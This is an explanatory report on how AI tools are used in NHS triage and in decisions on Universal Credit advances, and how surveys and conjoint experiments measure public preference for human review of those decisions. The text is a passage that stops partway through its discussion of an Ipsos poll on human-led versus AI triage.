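# Human review of AI-assisted decisions in NHS triage and UK benefits: what the public prefers and what the law can require

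## Where AI enters triage and benefit decisions, and where a human can stand

The National Health Service (NHS) and the UK benefits system have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) in decisions that staff used to make alone. In the NHS, these are triage decisions about how urgently a patient needs care and which service should provide it. In the benefits system, they are decisions about whether a claimant gets money and how soon. Software can now sort these cases, advise the staff who handle them or, in some places, decide them outright. People disagree about how much of this work humans should still do.

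The most commonly offered remedy is human review, in which a person with authority to change an AI output or decision examines it before or after it takes effect. This can mean a GP reading every patient's answers before anyone replies, or an official looking at a refusal weeks later because the claimant complained. A survey answer in favour of "a human", or a law that requires one, is hard to interpret without knowing which arrangement the respondent or drafter had in mind. The two decisions below show the range.

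### One cough, three routes

*The NHS App, from digital front door to lifelong companion* (Clow and Hope, 2026) illustrates the NHS's plans for its smartphone app in England with an invented patient called Alex. Alex is 39, stopped smoking six months ago, was recently diagnosed with type 2 diabetes, and has had a cough for four weeks that he feels is getting worse. What happens to him depends on which software his GP practice has bought.

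On the ordinary route, Alex fills in an online form. Under NHS guidance for surgeries, last edited in April 2026, he must confirm that he does not need urgent help. If he enters a "red flag" symptom, one that may signal an emergency, the form directs him to acute care, and no member of staff has to act first. Otherwise the form goes to the practice, where a GP or another professional reads it and decides whether to offer advice or an appointment. According to Health Tech World's *24/7 GP appointment booking is now live in the NHS App* (2026), such requests typically go to the practice's inbox, where a receptionist or doctor aims to sort them within 24 hours. The practice can change its decision at any point.

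Automation in triage is older than this form. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026), the protocol for an evaluation due to finish in January 2027, gives the example of NHS 111, the national advice line and website. NHS 111 uses deterministic algorithms, which are fixed rules that give the same result for the same answers. Much of the process is automatic, with call handlers and clinicians involved in some cases. When information is limited, the rules may send people to a higher level of care than they need. The newer tools combine similar rules with machine learning, which finds patterns in past data.

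### The NHS App tool and its pilot

The government wants everyone to have the second route. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care*, published in July 2026, announced an AI triage tool inside the NHS App. The tool asks about the patient's condition and adapts each question to the previous answers. It then either directs the patient to a service (a GP appointment, a pharmacy, A&E, a community service or advice on self-care) or gives clinicians the information they need to prioritise the case. HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* adds that the tool may ask for photographs, and that it writes a summary of symptoms to help clinicians diagnose and prioritise patients.

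The pilot took place at Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership, a rural practice in Sussex with 23,000 patients on four sites. NHS England reports 29% fewer people queuing on the phone, with patient satisfaction maintained. NHS England plans to reach more than 200,000 patients within twelve months, all of them in London according to HTN, and every app user by April 2028. Patients will still be able to contact their practice in the traditional ways.

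The 29% figure refers only to the phone queue. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* pointed out that NHS England has not published how many patients used the tool, whether demand moved from the phone to online requests, or whether the practice's total workload fell. A practice's phone queue could shrink by 29% while its total number of requests stayed the same. A shorter queue also doesn't show whether the tool sent patients to the right place.

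More information is public about the software used in the Sussex trial. Visiba, which sells triage systems to health services, says the trial used its technology. *AI enabled triage at the front door of primary care*, an evaluation by Painter, Leung and colleagues that Visiba hosts on its website, describes an earlier installation at an NHS partnership. Patients answered questions through a web link, or a receptionist answered for them over the phone. The software returned one of eight levels of urgency and a list of possible diagnoses, which clinical staff used to choose the right professional and timeframe.

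The evaluation covered 336 patients who would previously have received a same-day appointment. The software rated 10.1% of them as needing assessment within an hour, 16.6% as needing it later that day, 60.4% as needing it between the next day and a month later, and 12.8% as possibly needing only self-care. By these ratings, nearly three-quarters did not need a same-day appointment. This makes such a tool attractive to an overloaded practice, but a mistaken rating could delay care for a patient who needs it that day.

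The University of Oxford is studying an extended version of the same product in Surrey and Sussex until August 2027. While the patient types answers into a text chat, the system reads the health record and adds a score for how medically complicated the patient is. For Alex, this would bring in his diabetes, which he might not think to mention when asked about a cough. The summary then goes to the clinical team. The university says a trained receptionist will use the system on behalf of patients who cannot use the app. Its partner at Visiba hopes the research may eventually make it possible to automate some pathways for certain groups of patients.

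It is not entirely clear whether a clinician sees Alex's answers before the app directs him anywhere. In the pilot this seems to happen. According to the NHS account that HTN reports, a clinician reviews the summary before the patient hears by phone or text message what to do next. For the national version, Clow and Hope write that AI-assisted triage "will include clinical review", which leaves open whether the review covers every case or comes before the patient acts. Their own prototype suggests that it does not come first. Alex answers some questions, reads "Based on your answers we are referring you for further diagnostics", and books the test, with no clinician in the sequence. The July wording, in which the tool *either* directs the patient *or* informs a clinician, is also consistent with this.

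One partnership reportedly uses prior review, but there is no public commitment to it elsewhere. The design may still be open. An NHS roadmap from later in July lists the London trial as current work, alongside "exploring ways to scale" the tool across England.

### Smart Triage, already in use

On the third route, the software books the appointment. Rapid Health's Smart Triage is one of eleven online consultation products on the NHS list of live app integrations for June 2026. Health Tech World reported in April that more than a million patients could use it through the app. Alex would describe his symptoms, get a triage result immediately and, if he needed an appointment, choose from an average of 61 slots.

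Unity Insights, a consultancy, found that the software allocated 91% of appointments at Groves Medical Centre with no staff or clinical intervention, according to Management in Practice. The evaluation ran from October 2023 to February 2024 with money from a regional NHS innovation body, Health Tech World's *NHS study reveals 73% reduction in waiting times* reports. The finding is hard to square with the July 2026 statement by Shaw and colleagues that final decisions in AI-enabled triage "remain subject to human review". An earlier version of their protocol is more careful. It describes fully automated triage as systems that route requests or allocate appointments with minimal human oversight, and calls it "not currently widespread". That description is defensible, although the evaluation indicates that Groves was already allocating most of its appointments this way.

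Rapid Health's *Service Definition* (2026), the document it supplies to NHS buyers, divides Smart Triage into clinical logic and routing rules. The clinical logic assesses the patient. The company maintains it centrally, and buyers cannot modify it. The routing rules turn an assessment into a local appointment type, service or pool of slots, and each practice can configure them as it likes. A GP who thinks the software assigns too little urgency to long-lasting coughs in recent smokers can send that outcome to a sooner slot, but cannot change the assessment.

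### From a claim to a payment

Universal Credit is the main means-tested benefit for people of working age, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs it in Great Britain. Someone who has just lost a job and has rent to pay, for example, applies online with details of their household, housing costs, earnings and savings. DWP checks these details and decides whether the claimant is entitled to the benefit and how much to pay. A claimant who disagrees must usually ask for mandatory reconsideration, DWP's internal review, before appealing to a tribunal.

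The first Universal Credit payment normally arrives about five weeks after the claim. To cover the gap, the claimant can ask for an advance of up to the amount of the first estimated payment. DWP's official transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, published in December 2025, describes a machine learning model that DWP trained on the outcomes of past advances. The model uses data from the live claim to estimate the probability that the request is fraudulent. If it classes the request as high risk, the system refers the request to a DWP employee before any money is paid, and the employee reviews the available information and approves or declines it.

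DWP designed this step so that the employee does not rely on the model. The referral carries no risk rating, and the employee does not learn that a model produced it. DWP also includes a control group of randomly chosen requests, so that a referral alone does not show that a request is under suspicion. A declined claimant may apply for another advance, and the refusal does not decide the underlying Universal Credit claim. According to the record, claimants can also appeal payment decisions "as standard".

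DWP says that a human always intervenes and decides. But according to the same record, claimants whom the model flagged and an employee then approved waited a median of one day longer than those with requests "that are approved automatically". The two statements are consistent only if DWP's assurance applies just to referred requests. A person reviews the case before any refusal prompted by the model, but other claimants can be paid without human review.

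DWP has withheld the scale of the model's use, and without the number of people flagged, nobody outside the department can work out how many honest claimants waited the extra day. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, from the campaign group Big Brother Watch, says the model profiled around one million people in a year. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that DWP's most senior official told MPs staff had rejected around 7,000 high-risk requests over three years. If the department paid advances at the 2024/25 rate of 1.4 million a year throughout, that is roughly one such refusal for every 600 advances.

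### Which DWP uses touch an award

DWP said in a 2025 written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*, that the advances model was its only machine learning model in live service at scale. The model affects when a claimant first receives money but does not change the award.

Other models assess the award itself. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* (2024) reports findings by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, that DWP had piloted similar models for claims involving people who live together, self-employment, capital and housing. These all affect how much a household should get, or whether it should get anything. When a model flagged possible fraud or error, a caseworker reviewed the claim by hand. If the 2025 answer is right, none of these pilots had become a live service at scale by then.

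DWP also uses data matching, which compares what a claimant has declared with other records, as Counsel's *Good decision making* notes in a survey, written for lawyers, of the department's digital tools. Matching can lead to a check on an award just as a risk score can, but it need not involve learning from past cases, so a statement about "machine learning models" leaves it out. Anyone drafting a rule for AI in benefits has to decide early whether the rule covers matching, since claimants will hardly notice whether a match or a risk score led to the check.

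### Five positions for a human

A person can take part in either decision at five points. These differ in how many cases the person sees and in whether the person acts before or after the result affects the patient or claimant.

| Position | In triage | In Universal Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding without AI | A GP reads an ordinary online form and replies | DWP's former practice of seeing every claimant face to face before paying an advance |
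| Deciding with AI advice | Wealden Ridge, where a clinician reads the AI summary and settles the next step | No clear example: staff who decide on advances do not see the model's score |
| Approving each output | The national app tool, if "clinical review" comes to mean that a clinician releases every result | Not the practice for advances, some of which go through automatically |
| Reviewing flagged cases | Smart Triage comes nearest, with staff involved in about one appointment in ten | The advances model and the piloted award models |
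| Reviewing on request afterwards | A patient rings the practice to dispute the result | Mandatory reconsideration and appeal |

AI advice and a request for approval can look identical on a screen. With decision support, a person considers the AI output among other things before making the decision. With approval, the AI has in effect made the decision and a person signs it off. Both put a human in the loop, meaning that a person must act before the output takes effect, but approval invites automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should lead one to question it. In practice, the difference depends on how much time and information the person has. At the partnership that Painter and colleagues studied, a clinician spent less than three minutes on the average request. That may be plenty for a sore throat, but for Alex it depends on whether the clinician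 spends those minutes on his record or only on the summary. The legal test is similar, in that a decision without meaningful human involvement counts as solely automated.

The NHS counts around 3.5 million visits a month to online consultation services through the app. If every visit led to a request that took a clinician three minutes, the total would be 175,000 hours a month. The real figure must be lower, since not every visit ends in a request and some requests take less time. Practices also already do much of this work. Still, the potential workload explains why suppliers and officials are drawn towards the lower rows of the table, where people see only a fraction of the cases.

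Reviewing only flagged cases saves the most labour while keeping a person involved, but the human check then depends on what the software flags. The DWP employee, however thorough and fair, will never see a request that the system passed. For advances, that is tolerable for the claimant because an unflagged request leads to payment. In triage, the same design would have clinicians check the patients whom the software classes as seriously ill, while those it wrongly classes as healthy would go home unchecked.

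Review on request has a different weakness because it depends on someone asking. A claimant who gets a refusal knows about it, but a patient whom an app has sent to the pharmacy may not know that anything went wrong.

### Why the two errors differ

A wrong "not urgent" classification has to be corrected before the illness gets worse. When Painter and colleagues had clinicians check the cases that the software had called non-urgent, the clinicians agreed with about 96% of the classifications. In 1.8% of cases, the software had allowed 24 hours but the clinicians wanted the patient seen within four. A review the next morning would come too late for these patients. Patients who have just read that their problem can wait also have less reason to call back.

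Such errors may be rare. The preprint *Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence vs General Practitioners Decision-Making in Same-Day Appointments Triage* compared Visiba's software with GPs' urgency ratings for 649 patients in the first half of 2024. The two agreed in 83.7% of cases across eight levels. Where they differed, the software was more likely to over-triage, rating a case as more urgent than the GP did, and GPs reclassified none of its non-urgent cases as emergencies. This is encouraging, but 649 patients are too few to rule out a dangerous miss once in several hundred requests, which would happen every day in a service for all app users. Over-triage also does harm when a patient who doesn't need a same-day appointment takes it from someone who does.

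A wrong benefit refusal does harm more slowly than a wrong triage decision, and it leaves a record. The claimant can dispute it and DWP can pay what it owes, so on paper the error is fully reversible. But money that arrives two months late does not undo an eviction or the interest on a doorstep loan. The harm is hardest to reverse when DWP refuses an advance, because people ask for one when they cannot cover their bills until the first payment.

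The difference also affects how much harm a delay for human review can do. Checking an advance before payment adds a median of one day, which is unpleasant but usually bearable. A day's wait for a clinician's approval could injure a patient who needed to be in hospital that afternoon, which is why even the ordinary NHS form sends patients with red-flag symptoms straight to acute care without human review. Review before a decision takes effect is therefore most needed for reassuring results in triage and for refusals in benefits.

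## How to measure a preference for human judgement and read the result

Whether surveys find that patients and claimants want human review at those points depends on how researchers ask. One person may want a human to make the decision, another may be content for AI to decide as long as a human checks the result, and a third may be worried about AI without any view on who should decide. A useful survey has to distinguish between these three positions.

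Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% used surveys, and 12.4% used experiments within surveys. The review warns that researchers often treat "trust", "attitude" and "acceptance" as the same thing, so two studies that seem to disagree may have measured different things.

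### Comfort and concern ratings

The simplest method is to ask people how they feel. A question might read "How comfortable would you be with AI deciding how urgently you need care?", with answers ranging from very comfortable to very uncomfortable. Researchers report the percentage who give each answer, or net support, which is the percentage in favour minus the percentage against.

When people rate how comfortable they are with AI, they aren't comparing it with an alternative. Alex, the patient with the cough, could be uncomfortable with AI triage and even more uncomfortable with waiting a day for someone to read his form. A finding that 60% of people are uncomfortable shows that they are worried about AI, but not that they would prefer a human or that a human check would reassure them.

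The 60% is also only an estimate, because the survey reached a sample. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, describes the margin of error as the price of not talking to everyone. For a simple random sample, the usual margin at 95% confidence is

$$\text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the share of respondents who gave the answer and *n* is the number of respondents. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 people say they are uncomfortable (these numbers are invented, like those in the other worked examples below). Then *p* is 0.6 and the margin is 0.03, or three percentage points. If researchers repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the ranges they calculated this way would contain the true figure.

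The margin of error for a subgroup depends on its size. If 100 of the 1,000 respondents had claimed Universal Credit and 60% of them were uncomfortable, the margin for claimants would be almost ten percentage points. This matters for benefits because a national survey may include few people affected by the decision.

Net support has a wider margin than the percentages behind it, because someone who moves from "against" to "for" changes it twice. With share *a* in favour and share *b* against, the margin is

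$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a+b-(a-b)^2}{n}}$$

If 45% of 1,000 people are comfortable and 35% are uncomfortable, net support is +10 points, with a margin of error of 5.5 points. Using the familiar three-point margin would greatly overstate the precision of that figure.

### Forced trade-off questions

In a forced trade-off question, people must choose between two options, each with a stated drawback. An example is "Would you rather have an AI assess you now or a nurse assess you in four hours?" The polling company Ipsos has asked the public a question of this kind about triage. The result is the share of people who choose each option, which comes closer than a rating to showing that someone prefers a human.

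A question that offers a choice between an immediate AI result and a nurse after four hours measures the preference for a nurse only at that wait. If 55% choose the nurse at four hours, the figure might be 80% at ten minutes and 20% at two days. Some of those who choose the AI would prefer a nurse if the waits were equal. The question also has no option for people who want an immediate AI result and a clinician's check soon afterwards.

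The stated trade-off also has to be realistic. If a survey gave the typical delay for a flagged advance as a week, when it is actually one day, fewer respondents would probably want review, and the finding would be of no use to DWP.

### Split-sample experiments

In a split-sample experiment, researchers divide respondents at random and give each half a different wording of the question. The halves differ only by chance, so any difference in answers larger than chance would produce comes from the wording. The Health Foundation, a health charity, used this design to test how a staff check changes support for AI in the NHS.

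The effect is the difference between the two shares, *p*₁ − *p*₂. Its margin combines the uncertainty in both halves:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

Suppose 500 people read that AI will decide how urgently patients need care, and 40% support it. Another 500 read the same sentence with "and a clinician will check every result" added, and 52% support it. The difference is 12 points, with a margin of error of 6.1 points, so the added words probably raised support by between 6 and 18 points. A five-point difference would have been too small to distinguish from chance, even though the margin of error for each group alone is only about 4.4 points.

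A policymaker can conclude from this result that promising a check makes AI more popular, but not that 52% of people want a check, since some of them would have supported the AI without one. The result also doesn't show how many people the wording influenced. A rise of 12 points could mean that it won over 12% of people and put nobody off, or that it won over 20% and put off 8% because the check sounded like a waste of clinicians' time. The question did not mention any drawbacks, so the people who approved of the check have not agreed to wait for it.

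### Conjoint experiments

A conjoint experiment varies many features at once. Respondents see two systems side by side and choose one, usually several times. Both descriptions cover the same features, such as who decides, how often the system errs and how long it takes, and a computer sets each feature at random. No respondent sees every combination, but across thousands of choices researchers can estimate how much each feature affects which system people choose.

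The usual result is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which Hainmueller et al., in *Causal inference in conjoint analysis*, introduced in 2014. To see what it means, imagine a triage system in which a clinician approves each result, competing against a particular rival. Take the probability that respondents choose it, and subtract the probability that they would choose it without the clinician when everything else stays the same. Then repeat the calculation for every other combination of features and rivals, and average the answers:

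$$\text{AMCE}=E\big[\,Y(\text{clinician},A)-Y(\text{no clinician},A)\,\big]$$

*Y* is 1 if a respondent chooses the system and 0 otherwise. *A* stands for all the other features, including those of the rival system, and *E* is the average over respondents and those features.

Nobody can observe the same choice both with and without the clinician, but randomisation makes this unnecessary. When the computer assigns the attributes independently, Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, show that the effect equals a simple difference between two averages:

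$$\text{AMCE}=\bar{Y}_{\text{clinician}}-\bar{Y}_{\text{no clinician}}$$

Suppose 200 people each compare five pairs of systems, which gives 2,000 systems, half of them with a clinician. Respondents choose 560 of the 1,000 systems with a clinician and 440 of the 1,000 without one. The average marginal component effect (AMCE) is 0.56 − 0.44 = 0.12, so adding a clinician raises a system's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points. The 56% is a marginal mean, which some studies report instead of or alongside the AMCE. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a conjoint on AI regulation with 14,239 respondents, uses marginal means for its main results.

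The calculation assumes that earlier pairs don't influence later answers and that it doesn't matter which system appears on the left. Researchers can partly test both assumptions. Each person in the example supplies ten of the 2,000 observations, so the margin of error also has to allow for similarities between one person's answers.

An AMCE of +12 points doesn't mean that 12% of people, or a majority, want a clinician. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, proved that the effect can have the opposite sign to the majority's preference. Suppose five patients choose between triage systems that differ only in clinician involvement and waiting time, with each combination equally likely to appear. Two patients care most about having a clinician and use the wait only to break ties. The other three care most about a short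 wait and, if the waits are equal, prefer no clinician. The AMCE for clinician involvement is positive, although three of the five would rather do without it, because the two who want a clinician give that attribute priority over the wait.

The pairs are random, and a coin toss decides between identical systems. Each of the first two patients chooses a system with a clinician 75% of the time and one without a clinician 25% of the time, so the effect of including a clinician is +50 percentage points. Each of the other three chooses them 37.5% and 62.5% of the time, so the effect is −25 points. The average effect across all five is +5 points, even though three of the five would rather not have the clinician.

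In *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* (2022), Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues accept this but defend the measure. Real candidates differ in many ways at once, so the result depends on how strongly voters care about each difference as well as which side they prefer. Most voters may prefer a right-handed candidate, all else equal, but hardly anyone votes on that basis. The same defence works for someone choosing between whole triage services. It does not support the claim that "most people want a human", and Bansak and colleagues consider it essentially infeasible to estimate the share who do from a conjoint experiment of typical size.

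### Deliberative research and observed behaviour

In deliberative research, members of the public learn about an issue and discuss it before they give their views. In a citizens' jury on triage, thirty people might spend two weekends questioning GPs, software suppliers and patients. The jury makes recommendations with reasons, and sometimes votes before and after the discussion. This is the best way to find out whether people still want a human check once they know it may last three minutes.

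A citizens' jury is a poor way to estimate a national percentage. If 21 of 30 jurors voted for prior review, the margin of error would be 16 percentage points either way, even if the organisers had picked the jurors at random. By the time they vote, jurors also know far more about the subject than most people do, and what they know depends on which witnesses the organisers invited.

Researchers can avoid hypothetical questions by observing behaviour, such as how many patients phone the surgery instead of using the app, or how many claimants ask for mandatory reconsideration. But what people do also depends on the options they have. A patient may phone because she has no smartphone, or use the app because the phone queue is forty minutes long. The 29% fall in the phone queue at the Sussex practice therefore isn't evidence that patients prefer AI. The advances model gives researchers even less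 to observe, because claimants can't choose a process without it and may not know it exists.

A low number of requests for review is just as ambiguous, because claimants may be satisfied, unaware of the right, or too tired to use it.

### Who answers the survey

The formulas above assume that researchers chose their respondents at random. Researchers recruit a probability panel this way, from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as all residential addresses. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, many of whom joined through an advert or social media. Both kinds of panel can answer online, so a reader can't tell from the phrase "online survey" which one a pollster used. AAPOR's *Standards best practices* (2022) attributes the growth of opt-in surveys partly to the rising cost of random selection.

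The ordinary margin of error does not apply to opt-in samples, because nobody knows each person's chance of being in one. Pollsters can still calculate a range, but Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* explains that it must rest on modelling assumptions. A larger sample narrows that range even if the assumptions are wrong.

Suppose that 30% of adults rarely use apps and that 80% of them want a human to handle triage, compared with 40% of other adults. The national figure is then 52%. In an opt-in online panel of 20,000 people, the first group might make up only 5%, because people who avoid apps seldom volunteer for online surveys. The panel would then give a figure of 42%, which is 10 points too low, even though the margin-of-error formula gives a margin of only 0.7 points.

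Pollsters try to correct this by weighting, or counting people from underrepresented groups more heavily. Here each person who rarely uses apps would get a weight of six, since they make up 30% of the population and 5% of the panel. If these panellists resemble the people who rarely use apps and did not join, the estimate rises to the correct 52%. But someone who avoids apps and still joins an online panel may be unusual. If only half of these panellists want a human, the weighted figure is 43%, hardly better than the unweighted one. Pollsters more often weight by age, sex, region and education, which may not capture app use.

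This problem is worse for this subject than for most, because people's willingness to deal with a screen affects both whether they join an online panel and how they answer a question about dealing with a person.

Weighting also makes estimates less precise, even in a probability sample. Langer Research Associates' *MOE* calls this loss the design effect. With a design effect of 1.5, a sample of 1,000 is as informative as a simple random sample of 667, and the margin of error on a 50/50 result grows from 3.1 to 3.8 percentage points.

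Some survey respondents answer dishonestly, and some are bots. In April 2025 the Bible Society, a Christian charity, published a report based on two YouGov online polls. The report found that monthly churchgoing in England and Wales had risen from 8% in 2018 to 12%, with growth among the young, according to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*. The polls had more than 19,000 respondents in total, judging by the figures in Lamb's *No miraculous rebirth of UK churchgoing, polling firm admits*. But Pew Research Center found that in the British Social Attitudes survey, which selects people at random, the share of 18- to 34-year-olds who were Christian churchgoers fell from 8% in 2018 to 6% in 2024.

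The Bible Society withdrew the report in March 2026, after YouGov found fraudulent responses in the 2024 data. In a statement quoted by Langer (2026) in *Opt-in Online Research*, YouGov put the effect of those responses at "a few points", while the supposed revival was only four points.

Langer's slides also cite Zhang and colleagues (2026), who found signs of AI bots in 6% to 19.6% of responses on most of the panels they tested, and in 41% on one. Screening helps, but Mercer found no single method that reliably solves the problem (*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, 2026).

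Opt-in samples are more useful for experiments than for estimating national percentages. Random assignment makes the two halves of a split sample comparable, even among volunteers. The effect applies to other people only if they would react similarly to the wording, and they may not. Pape and Price (2026), whom Langer also quotes, found smaller question-wording effects in probability panels than in opt-in ones.

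### The permit experiment

Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, ran a conjoint experiment with 2,143 people in the UK in December 2019, nearly three years before the release of ChatGPT. The experiment is useful here because it varied human involvement in a government decision together with accuracy, cost and the chance to appeal, although it is an early result and concerned permits rather than triage or benefits.

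Everyone compared five pairs of systems that the Home Office might use to decide on work visas, then five pairs that a council might use to decide on residents' parking permits. A random half read that permits depended on location, which left the council little discretion. The other half read that permits depended on need and caring responsibilities, which left the council a lot of discretion.

Human involvement had four levels, in which the algorithm made 100%, 75%, 50% or 25% of the decision. The table gives the main estimates as percentage-point changes in the chance that respondents chose a system.

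| Change in the system | Visa | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 90% accurate instead of 80% | +8 | +7 | +4 |
| Algorithm 99% accurate instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Cost of £50 instead of £10 | Not tested | −10 | −9 |
| Cost of £100 instead of £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| Cost of £1,000 instead of £10 | −20 | Not tested | Not tested |
| No appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
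| No information about the algorithm | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| Private developer instead of government | −5 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Personal data not shared | Not tested | +7 | +8 |
| Human share of 25% instead of none | +1 | +1 | +4 |
| Human share of 50% instead of none | +3 | +1 | +1 |
| Human share of 75% instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |

In the visa task, raising accuracy from 80% to 99% had roughly four times the effect of raising the human share from none to 75%. Cost mattered about as much as accuracy. Horvath and colleagues concluded that accuracy and cost influenced people more than human involvement did. The university of three of the researchers announced the study under the headline *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness*. Both statements fit the data, but someone who read only the headline would overestimate the boost.

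For parking permits that depended on need, the researchers report that people preferred to cap the human share at 25%. Perhaps respondents did not trust council staff to judge who was needy enough. The evidence for this preference is weak, though, because it rests on an estimate of four points that the researchers mark as significant only at the 10% level, looser than the customary 5%.

The ranking of the attributes depends heavily on the levels that the researchers chose. Going from 80% to 99% accuracy cuts errors from one decision in five to one in a hundred, and £1,000 is a hundred times £10. Nobody can say what change in human involvement would be equally large. If the experiment had compared 97% with 99% accuracy, human involvement might well have come out ahead. The wording of the human involvement levels is also unclear. If an administrator processes an application "with 25% of the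 decision made by the computer algorithm", she could be deciding most cases herself or part of every case.

The paper is also unclear about who bears the cost. Its list of attributes describes a cost to the applicant, but its example screen describes a cost to the government.

The experiment cannot show whether people prefer a human to AI, because every system on offer used AI. Horvath and colleagues define acceptance as agreement that AI is appropriate for a service, but respondents who thought it inappropriate still had to pick one of the two systems. Even at the lowest level of human involvement, an administrator processed the application. No level amounted to human review, because none specified whether the administrator could overrule the algorithm. The right to appeal is the closest feature to human review, and removing it reduced support for a system by 9 to 12 points, far more than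 any change in the level of human involvement. Respondents were not told who would hear the appeal, so some may have valued having the decision checked again more than having a human check it.

The sample came from an opt-in panel whose demographics matched the 2011 census. Only 479 of the 2,143 respondents passed all three attention checks. People who click at random pull every estimate towards zero, so the true effects may be larger than the table shows. The main patterns held when the researchers analysed only the more attentive respondents, though the estimates became less precise.

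Human involvement mattered much more in a newer experiment. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between systems that would screen their own applications. Having a human decide after AI suggestions, rather than AI deciding alone, raised the chance of choosing a system by 29 percentage points, as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants did.

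Part of the contrast with the permit study probably comes from the wording. "AI suggests, human decides" makes clear who makes the final decision, which a percentage does not. The job seekers were also judging a system that would judge them, whereas the British respondents were choosing a visa system for other people. The studies also differ in country, date and type of decision, and these two studies can't separate the explanations. The job seekers came from Prolific, another opt-in panel, where about 4% to 6% of responses are AI-generated according to research that Langer cites. For triage and benefits, the safest conclusion is that a small effect of human involvement in one conjoint doesn't show that people care little about it.

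### What a preference can justify

If a good survey found that most people want a clinician to approve every triage result, would that be a reason for the NHS to require it?

Horvath and colleagues argue that a public body issuing permits uses the state's power to coerce people or grant them privileges. They add that people who lack confidence in the procedure may avoid the service, disobey its decisions or refuse to recognise its authority. This description fits benefit decisions well. Someone who needs Universal Credit must deal with DWP, whereas a customer who dislikes a bank's software can try another bank.

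The argument uses "legitimacy" to mean both that people regard an institution's authority as rightful and that it actually is rightful. Surveys can measure only what people think. Their results support a rule only if we also assume that a body with power over people owes them a procedure they can reasonably accept. On that assumption, if several procedures are lawful and similarly safe, what people say they would accept is a good reason to choose one over another.

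One objection is that the majority may be misinformed. Respondents who ask for a clinician may imagine a doctor with their full record and plenty of time, when the real check would be a quick look at a summary. They may also not know how often the software and clinicians make mistakes. If their preference would disappear once they learned these facts, it is a weak basis for a rule that could delay urgent care.

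The natural reply is to inform people and ask again, through deliberative research or a survey experiment that gives some respondents the facts. In the permit study, people who were better at recognising examples of AI did not want significantly more or less human involvement than those who were worse at it. This is only limited reassurance, because someone can recognise AI in a music app and know nothing about how officials review AI decisions.

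How far the objection succeeds depends on why people want a human. Evidence that reviewers miss most errors should change the minds of people who want a human to catch errors, but it doesn't address the concern of people who want someone to hear their case. Wang and colleagues tested this by varying the error rate. If people valued an appeal only for correcting mistakes, they should have valued it more when the system wrongly rejected 30% of qualified applicants than when it rejected 10%. They did not, and any change was within the five-point limit the researchers had set in advance. This suggests that people value the procedure partly for its own sake, though Wang and colleagues concede that applicants may instead have doubted whether an appeal would work in a system that made so many mistakes.

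A second difficulty is that the people affected may be a minority of those polled. Suppose 10% of adults claim a benefit and 70% of them want a human to review every refusal before it takes effect, while only 40% of everyone else does. A national poll would find 43% in favour, and a minister could truthfully report that most of the public did not want the review. This problem is extreme in the visa task, because most of its respondents would never need a British visa.

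Researchers can deal with part of this by surveying enough claimants to report their views separately. An experiment on AI in benefit decisions has since included claimants. How much extra weight their answers deserve is a political question. Taxpayers also have a stake because they pay for the reviewers, but it is smaller than the stake of a person whose rent depends on the decision. In triage the conflict is milder because almost everyone is eventually a patient, although people without a smartphone could still lose out to a majority who like the app.

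The most serious objection is that rights do not depend on polls. A right to challenge a decision matters most to people the majority would rather not spend money on. A refused claimant who is entitled to have a person reconsider the case keeps that entitlement even if a survey finds little support for it. Public support for human review also does not make a token review adequate. Wang and colleagues, who found strong demand for human involvement, say that preferences do not settle whether any provision is legally adequate.

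This objection is correct, but preferences can still inform many decisions about how review works. A right to human review rarely specifies whether the review happens before or after the decision takes effect, who carries it out, or whether the claimant can speak to that person. Public bodies have to decide these things, and the wishes of patients and claimants are a better guide than the software supplier's convenience. A survey could be a good reason for DWP to offer a phone call with the official who reconsiders a refusal, but it could not justify abolishing the appeal because 60% of the public thought appeals cost too much.

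## Whether people want a human or AI to assess them first

Just over half of British adults choose triage led by humans when made to choose between that and triage with AI tools, according to Ipsos' *AI Tracker* (2025), which surveyed 3,727 adults between 30 May and 4 June 2025. King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) examines how much this preference depends on which human people have in mind, and what they want once AI is in use. Focaldata surveyed 2,093 UK adults for it between 24 and 30 March 2026. Neither survey included a direct question about AI triage in which a clinician approves every result.

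### The choice that Ipsos offered

Ipsos asked respondents which of two statements best matched their views. The first was that the NHS should keep triage led by humans, so that a person assesses patients near the start, even if this is slower and more expensive. The second was that the NHS should use AI tools to help with triage and save time and money, even if this may mean that no human assesses patients at first.

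| Answer | All | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-led triage | 52% | 59% | 44% |
| AI tools | 38% | 29% | 47% |
| Neither | 6% | 6% | 6% |
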